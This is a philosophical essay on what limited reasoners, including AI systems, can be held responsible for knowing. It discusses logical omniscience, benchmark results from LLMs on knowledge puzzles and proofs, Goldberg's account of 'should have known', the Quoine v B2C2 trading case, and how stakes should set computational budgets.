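The scores below combine accuracy on "yes" and "no" puzzles, and 1 is perfect.

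| Model | Full view, classic story | Full view, new story | Partial view, classic story | Partial view, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing a puzzle's story made little difference to the models' performance when everyone in it could see everyone else, so the models had not just memorised the classic puzzles. Aaronson's account would count this as knowledge of a whole family of questions. But that family is limited, because the same models did badly when people could see only some of the others.

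Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns and have limited ability to reason about knowledge. The drop is only weak evidence for this, since the partial-view puzzles also take more work. That work is still small, though. At least eight of the ten people in those puzzles have the status in question, which leaves only 56 possible worlds at the start. An ordinary program could go through them almost instantly, so no limit based on polynomial time would excuse a failure here.

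Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did no better than chance even on the easiest puzzles. This may be partly because the instructions required the answer on the first line and the explanation after it, so a model that did not reason before responding had to give its answer before working it out.

### Whether language models apply logical rules

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that language models don't reason at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

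1. A language model takes a limited stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Mathematically, this makes it a Markov kernel, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state alone.
2. Training makes these probabilities match the patterns in a body of text. It does not require the model to treat logically equivalent texts alike or to obey rules such as modus ponens.
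3. When the output looks logical, it therefore reflects regularities in the data, and these may fail at any point.
4. Reasoning means thinking in a logical and systematic way, so what language models do is statistical inference and not reasoning.

If Højer is right, it is a mistake to describe such a system with a logic in which the agent applies rules of inference.

The Markov description does not by itself show that language models fail to apply logical rules. Any computer with limited memory also moves to its next state on the basis of its current one, including a computer running a proof checker, which does apply logical rules. The point about training is more serious, but a system may learn to apply a rule because doing so helps it predict text, even if nothing in its training requires the rule.

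The test results also count against the stronger version of the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct proofs for 72% of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's problems, which use meaningless letters, so remembered facts could help little. On one problem, it and three other models found an eight-step proof, shorter than the one an automated theorem prover produced. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified results on the Navier–Stokes equations that AI systems helped obtain, and a proof that passes a checker follows the rules regardless of what process produced it.

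Højer is right that nothing guarantees this behaviour, as the faulty steps that models later rejected show. He also proposes a way to measure the problem. If y follows from x by some rule, a model respects the rule to within δ when, given x, it assigns y a probability of at least 1 − δ. Measuring δ would be useful to anyone applying a step-counting logic to a language model, since those logics assume that δ is zero.

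This dispute doesn't affect algorithmic knowledge or the cryptographers' extractor-based definition, because both define knowledge by what a system outputs, regardless of how it produces the output. An auditor can check a complete proof without deciding whether the model reasoned. If the model gives only an answer, the auditor has to rely on how often the model has been right about similar questions under similar conditions.

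## What a limited reasoner can be held responsible for knowing

Testing can show that a system got an answer wrong, but not whether the error should count against it. That depends on the accounts' third disagreement, over whether computational limits change what a reasoner ought to believe or only excuse it for falling short. On the first view, the stranger who cannot factor the 2,048-bit number N may fully meet the requirements of rationality, while on the second the stranger falls short of them but should not be blamed.

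### Omniscience as an ideal

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that rationality requires certainty about every logical truth. Richard Foley had objected that complete knowledge of the empirical facts would be just as good an ideal, and nobody thinks rationality requires that. Smithies answers by imagining a demon that deceives a woman's senses so thoroughly that nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false. She may still be perfectly rational, since she responds sensibly to how things seem. But if the demon makes contradictions seem true to her and she believes them, she becomes less rational.

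David Christensen, whom Smithies quotes, gives a more ordinary example. Kelly has seen a grizzly cub close by and knows how dangerous that is for anyone, but she never connects the two facts. Cherry also knows the danger, but doesn't know that Kelly is near a cub. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly, since Cherry couldn't have worked out where the cub is by reasoning alone. Christensen says that eliminating every mistake like Kelly's leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience.

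To explain the difference, Smithies proposes that the justification for believing a logical truth comes from the logical fact itself, and that a proof only enables someone to use a justification they already had. One can write p × q = N as a propositional formula about binary digits, so on this view the stranger has always had complete justification for believing that p divides N.

The bear example supports a weaker conclusion than omniscience. Kelly fails to draw a conclusion one step away from two beliefs she already has, whereas trial division could take the stranger 10³⁰⁸ steps. By appealing to a limit, Christensen treats these as the same failing in different degrees. Someone who thinks the number of steps matters can agree that Kelly reasoned badly but deny that the stranger did.

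### The argument from "ought implies can"

Smithies sets out the main objection to his view in five steps:

1. If rationality requires logical omniscience, then I ought to be logically omniscient.
2. If I ought to be logically omniscient, then I can be.
3. So if rationality requires logical omniscience, I can be logically omniscient.
4. I cannot be logically omniscient.
5. So rationality does not require logical omniscience.

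Step 4 is hard to deny, since there are infinitely many logical truths and no limit on how complicated they get. Smithies rejects step 3. People with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, may be unable to give up this belief, but it is still irrational. In Christensen's words, "we need not grade on effort" when we assess rationality. If one person's inability doesn't remove a requirement of rationality, it is unclear why an inability that everyone shares should.

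Step 3 follows from the first two steps, so one of them must be false. Smithies thinks the meaning of "ought" determines which one. In a thin sense, people ought to meet an ideal whether or not they are able to, so step 2 is false. Richard Feldman's examples are that chefs ought to make delicious food and jugglers ought to keep the balls in the air. In a thick sense, people ought to do something only if others can hold them responsible for doing it, with praise or blame. Step 2 is then true, but step 1 is false.

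This is a good reply to the argument, but Smithies concedes that in the thick sense an agent's obligations depend on its capacities, so nobody can hold the stranger responsible for failing to be omniscient.

"Can" needs to be defined as carefully as "ought". *Reasons and Abilities* raises three possible meanings: what a person is able to do as things stand, what they could do with a stronger will, or what is humanly possible. The stranger is physically able to write down the 308 digits of p, and lacks only a way to work out what they are. Smithies counts an option as within someone's capacity only if they can take it on the basis of good enough reasoning, which correctly puts writing down p beyond the stranger's capacity.

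### What the ideal is good for

A limited reasoner can't simply try to get as close as possible to the ideal beliefs. Suppose someone receives a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that they can only guess which is which. The ideal is certainty about all 100. But Smithies says the reasonable degree of confidence in each is one half, and that a lucky guesser who was confident in the right 50 would have reasoned badly.

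Ideal and ordinary standards can even lead to opposite actions. In another of Christensen's examples, someone has proved a fairly complex theorem, checked the proof several times, and can bet a house against a nickel that it is correct. If the house is worth $400,000, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of a mistake is below about 1 in 8 million, and no sensible person trusts their checking that much. Yet the ideal standard requires accepting the bet, because the theorem is a logical truth.

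Smithies concludes that a limited reasoner approaches the ideal by reasoning better, not by matching the ideal answers. This seems right, but practical advice then comes from an account of how to reason well within limits, which feasibility-based accounts try to provide.

The ideal is still useful for measurement. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, compare methods of moral reasoning by their "regret", the expected loss relative to an agent with unlimited resources. They compare only methods that use the same resources, so a system isn't rated worse merely for having fewer. An auditor can measure regret only if the ideal answer is available, as when the auditor creates a factoring problem by multiplying two primes.

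### Minimal rationality and useless conclusions

Christopher Cherniak's theory of minimal rationality (1986) requires a believer to draw some, but not all, of the conclusions that follow from its beliefs. *Logical norms as defeasible obligations* (De Benedetto and Marra, 2024) borrows his example of someone near a dam who believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. Other people expect this person to conclude that the dam will break and to act on that conclusion. If believers never drew such conclusions, nobody could predict their actions from their beliefs.

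A limited reasoner can't be expected to keep all its beliefs consistent, since checking even a hundred beliefs by truth table is infeasible. Gilbert Harman pointed out that even easy conclusions may not be worth drawing. For example, "I am in my office" implies "I am in my office or all penguins are robots". Each such inference takes only a moment, but a reasoner that made them all would fill its memory with useless beliefs.

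Harman also noted that logic doesn't determine which belief to give up. Suppose someone expects to find cereal in the cupboard because they put it there yesterday, but they look and find none. They should stop believing that the cereal is still there, not infer that it must be. Harman concluded that logic has no special connection with reasoning.

Other philosophers keep a connection but weaken it. On one version, a reasoner ought to believe only those consequences that it is considering. On another, it merely has a reason to believe them. De Benedetto and Marra object that these rules mix logic with practical limits. They hold that a reasoner has an obligation to believe each logical consequence of its beliefs, but that it also has obligations to save time, effort and memory, which may outweigh the obligation to believe. What the reasoner ought to believe, all things considered, depends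 on how these obligations weigh against each other.

An outweighed obligation still exists, which fits the stranger's case well. The work of factoring N outweighs any obligation to believe that p divides N. But if somebody writes down p, the stranger can confirm with one division that it divides N, and ought to believe it. De Benedetto and Marra give no weights and don't assume that every conflict has a resolution, so their theory doesn't settle close cases, such as whether to run a test that takes an hour.

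### What a speaker takes on by asserting something

Speakers who assert something invite other people to rely on it. Those people criticise a speaker who refuses to accept what follows from the assertion, at least when the consequence is obvious. Hawke and colleagues treat this commitment to logical consequences as separate from knowledge, and speakers can be committed to much more than they know.

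A speaker who asserts something is committed to all its consequences, but has to act on a consequence only when someone presents a derivation that the speaker can check. For example, a supplier who advertises a number as prime implicitly denies that it has any divisor between 1 and itself. If someone produces a divisor, the supplier must withdraw the claim, even if finding the divisor took years. Whether the supplier should have found it earlier is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much work that would have taken. Similarly, a language model that rejects a step of its own proof must withdraw either the step or the rejection.

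The commitment weakens when a speaker makes many claims at once. Authors often believe each sentence in their book but admit in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. De Benedetto and Marra explain this by limited attention, since nobody can hold a thousand sentences in mind. But even with unlimited attention, an author who is 99.9% sure of each of a thousand independent claims should be only 37% sure that all of them are true. The author has to defend or withdraw each claim that someone challenges, but need not be confident that they are all true.

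### Not looking and not being able to find out

The stranger would remain ignorant of N's factors after any search the stranger could carry out. The engineer who installed a number advertised as prime without testing it could have learned in about a second that it was composite. But failing to check is not always a fault. The host of a ball who knows that 113 guests came could find out that 113 is prime by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, but nobody would blame the host for not doing so.

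The host differs from the engineer because nobody relies on the host to know about primes. Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, makes such reliance central. On his account, a person should have known something when three conditions hold:

- someone else has, or would have, a legitimate expectation about what the person knows;
- meeting that expectation would require the person to know it;
- the person does not know it.

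Many such expectations come from social roles. For example, patients may expect their doctor to keep up with research, so a doctor who still thinks that stress causes stomach ulcers should have known that bacteria cause them. *Normative expectations in epistemology* (Goldberg 2021) adds expectations that someone has completed an inquiry or consulted experts. The people who rely on someone need not know the answer themselves; the engineer's customers only have to expect the engineer to test the numbers.

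Goldberg distinguishes "should have known" from blame, so one can say that an AI system should have known a number was composite without deciding whether the system can properly be blamed. He also denies that "ought implies can" applies to these expectations, since a person may be in no position to know something that they should have known.

Much of the apparent conflict with feasibility-based accounts disappears when we consider a longer period. A doctor at a patient's bedside may have no way to learn about a new treatment in time, but could have read about it last month. If "can" covers everything a person could have done since taking on the role, the doctor was able to know. The conflict remains only when nobody could have met the expectation at any time. A supplier who guarantees that no one will ever factor N has created such an expectation, and is at fault for making the promise.

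Goldberg goes further and argues that an unmet expectation makes the resulting belief defective. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* discusses an example in which Jackie thinks that she and Jill need only apples from the market, because she has failed to find out that they also need milk. Evidentialists judge a belief by the believer's evidence, so they can criticise Jackie's failure to check without criticising the belief itself. The engineer's belief that the number was prime also raises the question of whether the belief itself was defective, since the advertisement was some evidence for it. Both sides agree that the engineer should have run the test, which is enough to hold the engineer responsible.

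A more serious objection is that people's expectations may be too low. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* describes a society that has no practice of sharing information about sexual assault, and another in which people actively distrust victims. If duties to know came only from such practices, nobody in these societies would have a duty to believe reliable testimony from victims. Similarly, developers in an industry where nobody tests software would not be excused just because customers had stopped expecting tests. Goldberg also allows general moral expectations that don't depend on a role, and the duty here would have to come from those.

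### Moral problems that are too hard

Obligations to know often depend on obligations to act well, and acting well can require a lot of computation. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) examines how much. Suppose a system must choose the best combination from n possible actions, and the value of a combination can't be worked out from the values of its individual actions. The system may have to compare 2ⁿ combinations, or n! sequences if the order matters. For 20 actions, there are about a million combinations but 2.4 × 10¹⁸ sequences, which a machine would need 77 years to compare at a billion per second.

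Stenseke finds similar difficulties in moral theories based on consequences, rules and character, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible if P ≠ NP. He then proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that limits on feasible computation also constrain moral behaviour, and suggests using it as a guide to responsibility. When an agent behaves badly, one should ask whether the task was computationally fair and whether the agent lacked something it needed, such as time, memory or knowledge. If the task was fair and the agent had what it needed, there are grounds for holding it responsible.

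The difficulty of a problem's worst case doesn't excuse a mistake in an easy case. A hospital system that has to rank 20 patients may be unable to find the best possible order, but it is still at fault if it places a sprained ankle ahead of a heart attack. Stenseke warns that a complexity analysis reveals little about a self-driving car's moral competence unless it accounts for what that particular car can do.

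He also points out that learning lets a system do the work in advance. Once it has learned the solution to a problem, it can apply that solution almost instantly when the problem recurs. A self-driving ambulance may have a fraction of a second to decide at a junction, but its developers had months to prepare it. The lack of time at the junction therefore excuses only mistakes that the developers could not have prevented.

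### What the programmer knew

A 2020 case in Singapore depended on what the people behind two automated trading systems knew. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021), a serious software error at Quoine, which ran a digital currency exchange, gave a trader called B2C2 a windfall profit. Quoine reversed the completed trades without B2C2's agreement, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

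In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine's defence relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release one party from a contract if the other knew about the mistake. But computer programs had made these contracts, and the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always led to the same actions. The Singapore Court of Appeal therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted.

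According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the judges applied a two-part test to the programmer. The first part is whether the programmer had actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer. The second is whether the programmer acted to take advantage of such a mistake. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because they should have known it. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

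The test does not assume logical omniscience. A deterministic program's code determines what it will do with every possible input, so under the possible-worlds definition anyone who knew the code would know all its future offers. The court asked instead what the programmer had foreseen or should have foreseen. It also considered the whole period from when the program was written to when the contract was made, whereas the trial court had considered only the time of writing. A programmer who learns about a fault once the program is running therefore can't rely on not having known about it when writing the program.

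This test would be harder to apply to a language model, which usually chooses its words partly at random and follows no list of rules that a programmer wrote. Its developers would seldom have actual knowledge that it would give a particular answer. Most cases would then depend on constructive knowledge, and therefore on how much testing the developers should have done.

### Three cases

Goldberg's conditions, combined with a budget, suggest that a reasoner should have known something if others legitimately relied on it to find out, and if a method it had, or should have had, would have given the answer within the budget for the task.

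| Case | Work needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A system passes on two supposed factors of N without multiplying them, and they are wrong | about 95,000 single-digit multiplications | it should have known |
| The engineer installs an advertised prime without testing it, and it is composite | close to 800 million single-digit multiplications for one Fermat test | the engineer should have known |
| A bank protects its data with N and does not know the factors | about 35 billion times the work of factoring RSA-896 | no fault |

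The verdict on the unchecked product is much the same without a computer. Multiplying the full numbers by hand takes more than a day, but finding the last three digits of the product takes six single-digit multiplications. If the wrong product is a random number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, the chance that its last three digits match those of N is 1 in 400. Someone with a minute to spare therefore can't use the length of the full calculation as an excuse for checking nothing.

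In the case of the untested prime, which test the engineer should have used depends on more than the budget. Some composite numbers pass the Fermat test, so an engineer could run it and still install a composite number. A security engineer should know about this weakness and use Rabin's test instead, but a hobbyist who doesn't know about it could be blameless for the same mistake.

The bank has no duty to know the factors of N, but it does have a duty to find out other things about its keys. Its engineers can check in a fraction of a second whether the two primes are close enough together to make N easy to factor. They should also follow public news about factoring, such as Weis's warning about 1,024-bit keys.

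### Who sets the budget

The people who would be harmed by a mistake have a strong claim to a say in the budget, because the reasoner and its owner save money by keeping it small. Higher stakes should also raise the budget, by an amount that depends on the method. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 advertised primes is composite and that installing a composite one would cost $10 million. Without testing, the expected loss is $1,000. Each round of Rabin's test at least halves the expected loss, so 20 rounds reduce it to about a tenth of a cent or less. If the mistake would cost $10 billion, ten more rounds would keep the expected loss about as low. They take about eight seconds, so it is reasonable to expect the engineer to run them.

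Higher stakes make no such difference for factoring N, because no budget the stranger could have would be enough. They instead create a duty to be cautious, for example by not promising that the key is safe. Saying that a question is open takes very little computation, but language models often fail to do so. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that many models were overconfident when filling in missing steps of proofs.

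A standard that depends on the reasoner's resources may seem to reward companies for building weak systems. In *Epistemological strata and the rules of right reason*, Cummins, Poirier and Roth hold that a reasoner can't be required to do what it is unable to do, and that what it can do depends on its architecture and resources. On that principle alone, a system that can't run a primality test has no duty to run one.

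But people rely on whoever fills a role, and they expect no less when a company gives that role to a weak system. Someone who can't do a job should not take it, and an employer who knows this should not offer it to them. If a system can't do what its role requires, the responsibility passes to the people who gave it the role, provided that they knew or should have known about its limits.

Deliberately building a weak system can be the right decision. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) observes that inability can cancel an obligation, but also that a containment measure deserves trust exactly when the system inside cannot get around it. Developers may have good reasons to build a system that can't break codes, but they shouldn't sell it to people who need to find out whether their codes can be broken.

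The limit often comes from a setting rather than from the reasoner's design. A company can save money by making a language model answer immediately, without first writing out its reasoning. If the model then gives a wrong answer that it would have corrected with a few hundred more words, it had no opportunity to find the mistake, but the company could have given it one.
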